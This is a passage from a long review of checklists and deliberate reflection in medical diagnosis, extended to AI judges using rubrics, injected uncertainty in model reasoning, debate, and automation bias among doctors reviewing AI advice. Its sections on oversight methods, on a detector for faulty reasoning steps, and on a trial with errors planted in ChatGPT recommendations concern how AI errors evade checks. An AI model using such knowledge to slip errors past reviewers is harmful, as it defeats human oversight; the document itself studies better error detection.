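Doctors can also use a checklist to review a conclusion they have already reached. *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions* (Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2013) tested this with 15 cardiology fellows who had 8 to 11 years of experience reading ECGs. The fellows first interpreted 12 difficult ECGs in their usual way, then verified six without a checklist and the other six with one. The checklist did not suggest a diagnosis, but covered calculating the heart rate, confirming the rhythm, looking for enlarged heart chambers and poor blood supply, and measuring certain intervals.

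| Second look | Errors before | Errors after | Readings improved | Readings made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a checklist | 148 | 145 | 8 | 7 |
| With a checklist | 134 | 108 | 19 | 4 |

Without the checklist, the fellows introduced almost as many errors as they corrected. With it, they removed a net 19% of their errors and spent an extra 28 seconds per ECG. All the fellows checked without the checklist first, so practice may explain some of the difference. The study did not measure confidence.

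In 2015, Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues tracked doctors' eye movements during a similar check. Doctors given a checklist corrected 0.27 errors per ECG, compared with 0.04 for those only prompted to analyse it. The checklist group also examined the important features more closely. This suggests that the checklist worked by directing attention, and that a general instruction to be analytical was a poor substitute.

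Summaries have overstated the 2013 result. AHRQ reports 0.39 errors per ECG with a checklist and 1.04 without. Those averages mix first and second readings and count a corrected error as minus one. First readings, which produced nearly all the errors, made up half of the readings with a checklist but two thirds of those without one. For first readings alone, the published totals imply a smaller difference, with 1.1 errors per ECG with a checklist and 1.6 without, and the ECGs read with a checklist were different from those read without one.

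Looking again also helps only if the doctor can learn something new. In another experiment by Sibbald's group, a checklist for examining the heart raised residents' accuracy from 46% to 51%, but AHRQ notes that it worked only when they could get more information while using it. A doctor who has only their own notes may realize from a checklist that they never listened for a particular murmur, but they still can't tell whether the patient has it.

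The ECG results have not always been replicated. In a 2019 experiment by Sibbald and colleagues, neither a content-specific checklist nor one about cognitive biases significantly reduced errors, even on ECGs designed to mislead.

### General checklists

The evidence is weaker for general checklists, which are attractive because one card works for every patient. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested the mnemonic SLOW, which prompts doctors to ask whether they are sure, look for missing information, consider the opposite and think of the worst case. Participants, from trainees to senior doctors, answered ten cases designed to trigger particular biases. Those using SLOW had to complete an on-screen checklist after each case.

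People with the checklist got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 for people without it. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases to 0.45 more, so a large benefit is unlikely in this setting. On the case designed to trigger overconfidence, 9 of 37 people with the checklist were right, compared with 14 of 37 without it, but this difference could be due to chance.

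The trial has serious weaknesses. About three quarters of the 300 people who started it gave up or gave unusable answers, and the remaining 76 were fewer than half the number the researchers had planned for. Participants with the checklist took only about two minutes longer over all ten cases, so they may have clicked through it without much thought. In separate interviews, doctors said they liked SLOW and felt that it improved their thinking, but their approval is a poor guide to whether it reduces errors.

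The ACT checklist for junior emergency doctors is similar. *Understanding diagnosis through ACTion* (Kilian, Sherbino and colleagues, 2019) describes its three items: look for alternative explanations, consider the consequences of missing them, and identify traits of the case that contradict the current diagnosis. The last item directs the doctor to evidence against the diagnosis, which "what else can it be?" does not. But *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error* (Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues) reports that accuracy did not improve significantly after doctors used the checklist.

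Shimizu and colleagues compared the two kinds of checklist directly in 2013. A list of possible diagnoses raised medical students' accuracy from 60% to 67%, mostly in difficult cases, while a general checklist had no significant effect.

### From written cases to patients

Better results on written cases may not lead to better care. Some of the researchers from the Berlin experiment later tested software that lists possible diagnoses for each patient. The trial, reported in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025), included 1,204 patients in four Swiss emergency departments, which alternated between periods with and without the software. When the software was in use, a resident examined a patient with a problem such as fainting or abdominal pain and typed in the findings, and the software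 suggested diagnoses.

The researchers counted a patient as at risk of a poor diagnosis if, within 14 days, the diagnosis changed or the patient needed unscheduled care or died. They also counted unexpected transfers to intensive care within the first day. In both groups, 18% of patients were at risk. After adjustment, the odds were 4% lower with the software, but the interval ran from 29% lower to 30% higher.

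In earlier tests, the software's suggestions had a pooled accuracy of 89%, so incomplete lists probably don't explain the whole result. In both groups, a senior doctor discussed every patient with the resident and may already have raised the alternatives the software would have suggested. The outcome was also an imprecise measure of error. Specialists who reviewed a sample of records found a missed opportunity to make the diagnosis in only 54% of the patients counted as at risk, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

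Al-Khafaji and colleagues found 14 evaluations of whether a checklist reduced diagnostic errors. Seven showed an improvement, six did not and one was mixed. Four of the five before-and-after studies were positive, compared with two of the six randomised trials, which suggests that some of the apparent benefit came from seeing the cases again. Checklists of tasks for doctors, such as taking a history or measuring an interval, succeeded more often than checklists aimed at their thinking. But the review counts lists of possible diagnoses among those aimed at thinking, so this result does not compare content-specific checklists with general ones.

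*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), a meta-analysis of 29 studies with 2,732 participants, provides the best pooled estimate. It covers other aids to reasoning as well as checklists. When three studies that trained people beforehand were excluded, the tools improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.10 to 0.29. If doctors' scores on a set of cases had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average gain would be 4 points. The analysis found no significant differences between subgroups, so the evidence for content-specific lists comes mainly from individual experiments such as the one in Berlin.

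### Checklists for AI reviewers

Developers often give an AI judge a *rubric*, a list of questions to ask about each answer. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters who writes the rubric. Judges had to choose the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs, with human preferences as the answer key. The researchers selected difficult pairs, including some in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone.

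Judges choosing between two options without a rubric mostly scored 40% to 50%, no better than guessing. The better systems reached about 58% with rubrics they wrote themselves and about 85% with rubrics written by people. The models' rubrics covered explicit instructions but often left out unstated requirements. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks even if the request doesn't mention them. Giving the models more computation did not close the gap.

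The gap may differ in size for ordinary answers, since these pairs were chosen to be misleading. Human rubrics may also have an advantage where the right choice depends partly on human taste. But their writers saw only the instructions, not the two answers, so they could not write items to favour the preferred one.

A poor rubric can make an AI judge less accurate than it would be with none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites an experiment in which rubrics generated by a simple method cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of AI judges, from 55.6% to 42.9%.

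A model's blind spots could get into a rubric generated in the usual way. In the version that *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses as a baseline, the judge reads the question, sketches what a strong answer should cover, lists the most likely failures, and turns these into four to seven questions. A model that overlooks a torn aorta when answering a question about chest pain may also overlook it when writing the rubric, which would then have no item about it.

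A false belief could do more damage than an omission. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2025) gives the example of an item that checks whether a response puts the height of Mount Everest at 8,849 metres. If the model that wrote such an item had the height wrong, responses that repeated its error would pass and correct ones would fail.

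The evidence that this happens is indirect. RubricBench shows that models leave out important requirements, but it doesn't test whether a model leaves the same things out of its answers and its rubrics. The survey also reports that rubrics from one model tend to be consistent with each other but differ considerably from those of other models. If so, a second rubric from the same model would probably repeat many of the omissions, while one from another model might fill some of them. A direct test would take one model's confident errors and count how many a reviewer caught with a rubric from that model, from a different model and from an expert.

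Human experts can supply checklist items without writing a new rubric for every question. For health questions, *RubricRAG* (2026) retrieves human-written rubrics for similar questions and gives them to a model as examples. The model's rubrics were closer to the human ones and helped judges prefer good answers, but they still fell short of rubrics written by people. This method should work best for common problems, since there may be no similar question with a rubric for an unusual case.

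Furuhashi and colleagues also tested using a checklist only when a judge seemed unsure. Each judge assessed the same answers ten times, and the system applied a checklist if the verdicts disagreed enough. This significantly improved results in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method when judges compared pairs of answers, but in none when they scored single answers. Because the rule is a form of confidence-based flagging, the system never applies a checklist when a judge reaches the same wrong verdict ten times.

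There is even less evidence for code review. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) tried to separate the effect of a written review procedure from that of the model's ability. But it used only one model and leaves open whether findings about human code inspection apply to AI reviewers.

The checklist behind the large improvement in *Critical or Compliant?* almost certainly contained the right item, because the researchers had planted the errors themselves, so it is comparable to the Berlin list that included the right diagnosis. None of these AI studies tested whether a checklist that omits the actual fault, like the incomplete list, would make reviewers more confident in approving the work than they would be without a checklist.

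## Being made to consider alternatives

A *forced alternative* makes doctors name or argue for an answer other than their first, however sure they are. They do this themselves, without a second reader, whereas a checklist gives them alternatives that someone else has thought of. Forced alternatives come from psychology experiments on overconfidence.

### Reasons against one's own answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people are overconfident because they look for evidence that supports their chosen answer and neglect the rest. Earlier research had found that when people said they were absolutely certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time.

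In the first experiment, 68 volunteers answered general knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, they chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right. For ten more, they had to write down every reason they could find for and against each option before choosing.

Listing reasons raised accuracy from 63% to 67%, although that could be chance, and lowered average confidence from 72% to 70%. Overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy, fell from 9 percentage points to 3. But most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers that people rated at 90% or 100%, which a confidence threshold would let through.

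In a second experiment, 200 other volunteers chose an answer first and then wrote only one or two reasons. In the table, calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| Reasons required | Overconfidence, without and with reasons | Calibration error, without and with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting the answer | 9.8 → 9.4 points | 0.020 → 0.018 |
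| One against the answer | 7.4 → 5.2 points | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 → 5.7 points | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Writing supporting reasons made almost no difference, presumably because people think of those anyway. Only the group that wrote a reason against its answer had a statistically significant improvement in calibration, and Koriat and colleagues concluded that the benefit came from contradicting reasons. But the group that wrote one reason of each kind improved by the same amount, 0.006, so it isn't clear that adding a supporting reason cancels the benefit. People also found it hard to argue against their own answers. Of the 66 who had to, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons.

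Lowering confidence makes errors easier to flag only if confidence drops more for wrong answers than for right ones, and the first experiment provides little evidence that it did. Confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, but almost not at all with the strength of the first reason against it. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to give contrary reasons lowers confidence in general, but that people still rely on supporting evidence to decide which answers to be surest about.

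A specific instruction seems to work better than a general appeal for care. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) asked some people to consider the opposite of what they believed and others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The first instruction reduced bias more, both when people judged new evidence on social issues and when they tested their impressions of someone's personality.

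Considering alternatives may help with a diagnosis even though a diagnosis has no single opposite. Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, cite research by Hirt and Markman in which considering any alternative outcome had benefits similar to those of considering the opposite. However, in *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), some lawyers listed reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case, and this did not improve their calibration.

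### The steps of deliberate reflection

Sílvia Mamede, a physician and researcher in Rotterdam, and her colleagues developed a medical version called *deliberate reflection*. Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022), in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, describe the steps:

1. Read the case and give a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
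4. List the findings one would expect if it were right but that are absent.
5. Name an alternative diagnosis and repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, then do the same for a third.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

Suppose the doctor treating the man with the torn aorta followed these steps. The doctor would list severe chest pain as support for a heart attack. At step 4, the doctor might notice that the ECG shows none of the changes a heart attack often causes. Step 5 would require another explanation, and a doctor who wrote "torn aorta" might notice that the pain had spread to the man's back. The procedure would fail if the doctor never thought of the aorta or hadn't asked where the pain spread.

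Doctors don't seem to adopt the routine after learning it once. Kuhn and colleagues had 28 residents study three worked examples and explain the method on video. One to three weeks later, these residents and 28 others diagnosed four new cases while thinking aloud. Contrary evidence, missing findings and alternative diagnoses made up 31% of the trained residents' recorded thoughts and 29% of the others'. Accuracy did not differ significantly either. Of the 99 residents who started, 43 dropped out, so the study could have missed a modest effect. But a hospital that wants doctors to reflect on their confident diagnoses probably has to require it.

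### A mixed record in medicine

Much of the method's reputation comes from experiments on *availability bias*, the tendency to overestimate how likely a diagnosis is when it comes to mind easily. For example, a doctor who has just seen a patient with hepatitis may be too quick to diagnose it in the next patient with jaundice.

In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Mamede, van Gog and colleagues gave residents cases that resembled ones they had recently seen but had a different correct diagnosis. Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on these cases and 2.19 on others. Both first- and second-year residents were more accurate when they went through the look-alike cases again using deliberate reflection.

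The reflective diagnosis always came second, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reflection from the effect of seeing the case again. The bias is also hard to reproduce. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* used the same method on 117 residents and found no significant availability bias.

According to Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), Stephen Pauker and John Wong argued in an editorial about the 2010 study that doctors have to use reflection selectively because it takes time. They objected that the study doesn't show how to recognise when a mental shortcut has become a harmful bias. A doctor who reflected only when in doubt would not reconsider a wrong diagnosis they were confident in.

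Mamede, Hautz and colleagues, in *Think Twice*, later tested which parts of reflection help. They recruited 167 doctors who had just taken the Swiss board exam in internal medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight difficult cases quickly, then took a second look at each one before giving a final diagnosis. The doctors were in four groups, each with different instructions for the second look. Scores run from 0 to 1.

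| Task on the second look | First score | Final score | Seconds spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No specific task | 0.21 | 0.23 | 79 |
| List findings for the diagnosis | 0.24 | 0.31 | 108 |
| List findings against it | 0.22 | 0.26 | 117 |
| List both | 0.19 | 0.25 | 129 |
| All doctors | 0.22 | 0.26 | 108 |

The overall gain was statistically significant but small, about a third of a case per doctor over the eight cases. The gains did not differ significantly between groups, and Mamede and colleagues concluded that simply returning to the case was enough. That conclusion is generous, because doctors with no specific task gained only 0.02 and the experiment was too small to rule out moderate differences between groups. Doctors who looked for supporting evidence gained the most. Koriat's results might suggest the opposite, but this experiment measured accuracy, not confidence.

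None of the four groups had to name another diagnosis. In earlier studies that used the full procedure on complex cases, accuracy rose by 40% or more in relative terms, compared with 22% in this study. But the full procedure took five to seven minutes per case, which Mamede and colleagues consider too long for real clinics.

In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students who had to consider alternative diagnoses were right less often than those who didn't. Some of the 186 students gave only a first impression, while others went through guided reflection with either two or six alternatives. The final diagnosis was right in 47% of cases with first impressions alone, 42% with two alternatives and 41% with six. Students who reflected changed 30 wrong diagnoses to right ones, but changed 40 right ones to wrong ones.

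The students often thought of the right diagnosis without choosing it. It was somewhere on their lists in 70% to 72% of cases. Prompted students in the Berlin checklist experiment also wrote down the right diagnosis more often than they chose it. Such a list could still be useful in a hospital, where a scan or blood test might show which diagnosis is right, but these students had only the written case. Their confidence in the first diagnosis hardly changed, so a supervisor could not have used it to decide which lists to read.

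Reflection improved accuracy in dermatology, but again had no clear effect on confidence. Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, showed 12 images of skin lesions to 61 final-year students in Brazil. The students had 30 seconds to diagnose each one. For the next three and a half minutes, one group listed visual features for and against the first diagnosis and two alternatives, while the other did a word search. Everyone then gave a final diagnosis.

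Accuracy rose from 46% to 50% with reflection and fell from 40% to 38% without it. About half of the final 11-point gap was there at the start, so the gap overstates the benefit of reflection, but the difference in the change in accuracy was statistically significant. Average confidence at the end was 64% with reflection and 59% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why the results differ

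Knowledge explains some of the disagreement. Hartigan and colleagues describe a study in which deliberate thought improved residents' accuracy on complex cases but made students less accurate, and they suggest that the method may require enough background knowledge. The dermatology students did benefit, but mostly on the lesions they were better at recognising:

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
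|---|---|---|---|
| Easier images, puzzle | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| Easier images, reflection | 77% | 69% | −8 points |
| Harder images, puzzle | 17% | 52% | 35 points |
| Harder images, reflection | 23% | 59% | 37 points |

On the harder images, students who reflected were still wrong more than three quarters of the time, with confidence close to 60%. The researchers sorted the images by the students' own results, so the split is only exploratory. The result fits the McMaster researchers' view that reconsidering a case can't make up for missing knowledge.

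Training that adds knowledge may therefore work better than teaching the steps of reflection. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, 91 residents compared alternative diagnoses for either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice and received feedback. A week later, the researchers tried to bias them towards a particular disease. On the cases vulnerable to this bias, residents scored 0.40 if they had studied the relevant symptom and 0.24 if they had not. Kuhn's residents, by contrast, had practised the steps of reflection on cases that were mostly unlike the later ones.

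Another difference is that Koriat's volunteers had the other answer in front of them, while a doctor has to think of one. Struggling to do so could even make the first answer seem stronger. The study of 186 students cites an experiment by Sanna and colleagues in which people who had to imagine many alternative outcomes showed more hindsight bias than those who had to imagine a few. The medical students did not become more confident when asked for six alternatives, but they wrote only three on average.

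The studies also used different comparisons. *Think Twice* and *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning* compared doctors' diagnoses before and after a second look, so any benefit from the extra time is counted as a benefit of reflection. The dermatology study had a control group that could also change its answers, but that group spent the extra minutes on a puzzle instead of the image. None of these experiments shows how much considering alternatives adds beyond an equally long second look without them.

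### Doubt inserted into a model's reasoning

With a language model, an operator can go further and write doubt directly into the model's reasoning. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested this on four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. The method lowers the model's stated confidence and then lets the model continue. Unlike deliberate reflection, it doesn't require a rival answer.

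The models solved maths problems step by step. After each step they stated their confidence that the step was right and that everything so far was right. Theron selected problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first wrong step in each faulty solution by comparing it with the correct solution. In a test of 100 faulty solutions that people had already marked, Claude picked exactly the right step in 85.

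This produced 2,017 errors. Each model's average confidence in its faulty steps was between 95.3% and 99.9%. Llama's confidence that it was still on track fell by at least 10 points at 8.7% of its errors, while a drop that large occurred at under 2% of the other models' errors. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, confidence in being on track separated sound steps from those at or after an error with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56.

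Theron then cut off solutions just after the faulty step, replaced the model's confidence scores with either 95% or 10%, and had the model continue each version eight times. To measure the effect of false alarms, Theron did the same with partial solutions that contained no error. The table shows how often the models reached the right final answer.

| Model | After an error, 95% → 10% | After a sound step, 95% → 10% |
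|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% |

The low score raised correction rates by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, so the models could fix some errors they had stated with near certainty. But most errors remained, and every model also abandoned some sound reasoning.

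Adding an instruction to re-examine the work whenever confidence was below 50% strengthened the effects in most cases. With the low score, Llama's correction rate after errors reached 32.5%, but its success after sound steps fell from 76.2% to 53.4%. It reconsidered its work in about 92% of continuations, whether or not there was an error.

A written remark worked better than a number. When Theron left the original scores in place and added a remark that the step seemed to contain an error, the models corrected 13% to 43% of the errors without any extra instruction. Theron did not try the remark on correct steps, so how often it would cause false alarms is unknown.

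We can probably learn little from the experiment about errors that a model makes every time, because Theron excluded problems that a model almost never solved, and many such errors would be on those problems. The models were also small and not trained as reasoning models. Nobody asked them to check their work in a separate prompt, so although they were confident in their errors, they would not necessarily have endorsed them on review.

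### How accurate a detector must be

Inserting doubt is worthwhile only if a detector can find enough of the faulty steps without flagging too many sound ones. Theron calculates the minimum *precision*, which is the share of flagged steps that really are wrong:

net gain per flag = p × g − (1 − p) × c

break-even precision = c / (g + c)

Here p is the precision, g is the gain when the flagged step is wrong, and c is the loss when it is right. For Llama without the extra instruction, g is 10.2 points and c is 13.0, so the break-even precision is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%.

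Suppose a detector flags one step in each of 100 Llama solutions. If 80 of the flagged steps are wrong, inserting doubt corrects about 8 wrong answers and makes about 3 right answers wrong. If only 30 of the steps are wrong, it corrects 3 answers and makes 9 wrong.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. If 100 of 1,000 steps are faulty, a detector that catches 80 of them can raise about 63 false alarms, or flag 7% of the sound steps, and still be precise enough. Llama's own drops in confidence would fall far short of this. They occurred at 8.7% of errors and 4.1% of comparable sound steps, so they would flag about 9 faulty steps and 37 sound ones, a precision of 19%.

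A probe might do better. Of the 50 confident answers that Wang's probe ranked as most suspect, about 80% were wrong. However, that test used a different model and financial questions, and the probe caught only a small share of the confident errors.

The break-even point varies widely. Without the extra instruction, it was 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral. With the instruction, it ranged from about 21% for Phi-4 to 81% for Mistral, but the Phi-4 figure comes from only 25 faulty and 18 sound partial solutions.

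These thresholds may be too low, because Theron measures the gain against an inserted score of 95%. An operator would normally leave the model's own score in place, and Llama corrected 13.4% of errors with its own score, compared with 10.6% with the inserted one. The gain over that baseline is only 7.4 points. If the loss on sound steps is still 13 points, the break-even precision rises to about 64%.

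A detector that runs after every step also has many chances to raise a false alarm. With a 5% false alarm rate, a solution with five sound steps before its first error has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm before reaching that error. Theron treats this as a loss of about 23 points in accuracy, which overstates the harm because a false alarm doesn't always ruin a solution. If each false alarm lowered accuracy by 13 points, the loss for Llama would be about 3 points.

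The same calculation works for people. The 186-student study implies that reflection corrected about 14% of wrong first diagnoses and made about 21% of right ones wrong. At those rates, reflection would help only if at least 60% of the diagnoses students reconsidered were wrong. About 53% were, so reflection lost slightly more right answers than it gained.

### Making a model argue for a rival answer

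Having a model argue for a different answer is a closer equivalent of deliberate reflection. If it has answered that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a follow-up prompt could ask it to name the best alternative, argue for it and then rate its confidence in both answers. In *debate*, a related method from AI safety research, two models, or two copies of one model, argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them.

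Both methods could help when the model has the right answer but gives it too little weight, as in a sizeable share of the errors in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*. A model that had to name an alternative might name the right one. Argument may help much less when a false belief is firm. The false beliefs that Slocum and colleagues implanted usually survived another model's arguments against them.

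A debate can also go wrong if neither side defends the right answer, or if the judge shares the first model's mistake. A model that argues well for any assigned position could talk a judge out of a correct answer, just as the medical students talked themselves out of 40 correct diagnoses.

The main thing to measure when looking for confident errors is how much further confidence falls on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence and 100 are wrong. If making it argue for a rival answer lowers its confidence to 75% on every question, the operator still can't tell which answers are wrong. If confidence instead falls below a threshold on 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones, a reviewer can find 60 errors by reading 150 answers.

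A fair test would also have the model argue for its first choice for one group of answers, as in Koriat's second experiment. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the extra reasoning and not from considering the rival answer.

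## People reviewing confident AI advice

In a hospital, the last check on an AI system's answer is usually a doctor who decides whether to follow it. This check depends on the doctor noticing when the answer is wrong. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, makes this less likely. Researchers first described it in aviation. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine didn't flag.

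### The trial in Pakistan

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors with training in AI would resist wrong advice from ChatGPT (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as the usual medical references. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

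*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. A blood test had found antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The altered advice suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells themselves, and cited results from an electrical muscle test that the doctors had never received.

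Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had been offered.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those cases, it got about 62% of the others right, a drop of 29 points. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the planted errors affected only participants who consulted ChatGPT, the drop among them was about 41 points.

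Part of that drop, though, comes from missing help rather than harm, because sound advice would have helped some doctors with cases they couldn't have solved alone, and the second group didn't get it. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it shows that the quality of the advice affected the doctors' diagnoses, but not that flawed advice was worse than none.

The study also can't show whether the course helped. Ashoo (2026) writes in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that the course made no difference, but every participant had taken it, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. The course may have prevented some errors, though not all of them.

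The researchers planted the errors, so the trial doesn't measure how confident ChatGPT is when it makes its own. A model's own errors may also be harder to catch if they tend to occur on cases that doctors find difficult too. In another 2026 study that Ashoo describes, junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians found none. As a group, they did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher.

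### Why reviewers accept wrong advice

One reason is that a wrong answer from a language model usually reads like a right one. Features such as length and hedging barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones in Apple's on-device model, so a reviewer has to know the subject or check the facts. The myasthenia case contained a clue, but a doctor would have found it only by checking whether the patient had been given the muscle test.

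Another reason is that following the advice usually gives better results. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a doctor on 75%, and they err independently. They will disagree on 300 questions, and the AI will be right on 225 of those. A doctor who always defers to the AI raises their accuracy from 75% to 90%, and each time they learn the outcome of a disagreement, the AI will probably have been right. But this doctor catches none of the AI's 100 errors. To be useful as a reviewer, the doctor has to recognise which 75 of the 300 disagreements are the AI's errors.

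The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that deliberately built up trust. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

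| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, though they still got fewer than half of those mammograms right. All the radiologists saw the ten right suggestions first, so the experiment doesn't show how much that contributed to their later errors.

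Other evidence on experience is mixed. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 radiology residents in which more training was associated with 91% lower odds of automation bias, although the sample was small. A larger experiment with heart sounds, described below, found no effect of experience.

### Who was right when doctors changed their minds

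To find out how many of an AI's errors a doctor caught, one has to sort the cases by whether the doctor and the AI were each right at first, because the doctor's overall accuracy with and without AI doesn't show this. Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020) sorted cases this way in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, a survey of 12 dermatologists who were also co-authors of the paper. Each classified about 100 images of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless moles. They later saw the same images with their earlier answer and an image-recognition system's classification and confidence.

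| At the start | Share of images | Doctor switched | AI's confidence | Doctor's confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55% | 0% | 75% | 68% → 80% |
| Only the AI right | 27% | 46% | 65% | 61% → 46% |
| Only the doctor right | 10% | 39% | 33% | 63% → 48% |
| Both wrong | 8% | 1% | 36% | 62% → 70% |

For every 1,000 images, the dermatologists corrected about 124 of their errors and gave up about 39 right answers. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 74%, but the AI alone scored 82%. In endorsed errors, where the doctors and the AI were both wrong, the doctors almost always kept their answer and became more confident in it.

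The same pattern appears with a language model. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer 16 dermatology questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw the answer and sources from a system built on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and could revise. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published figures imply these counts:

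| At the start | Decisions | Right after seeing the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only the AI right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the doctor right | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |

As reviewers, the doctors caught 31 of the AI's 92 errors, or about a third. They also got 67 of the 644 questions wrong that the AI had answered correctly. The dermatologists in the 2020 study also caught about a third of their system's errors. In both studies, doctors rarely caught an error that they had made themselves when working alone. Asking a doctor to review the AI's answer is unlikely to help if the doctor shares its mistake.

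### Recording one's own judgment first

Having doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see AI advice might make them less likely to follow wrong advice. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), earlier research found that this kind of *cognitive forcing* reduces over-reliance on AI. However, a recent trial in medicine found no such benefit.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. About 60% were practising doctors, and the rest were final-year medical students. The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but then lowered its accuracy with each set of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half of the participants gave their own classification before seeing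 the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's first.

Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the answer first. The two groups did about equally well when averaged over all four blocks, so the surprising gap at the end may not recur in a larger trial. But the results don't support the idea that judging first protects doctors from a failing system.

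The participants seem to have doubted themselves more than the AI. Those who judged before seeing the advice had about the same initial accuracy in the later blocks as in the first, but their initial confidence fell. Only 12.5% of all participants reported afterwards that the system had got worse, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes.

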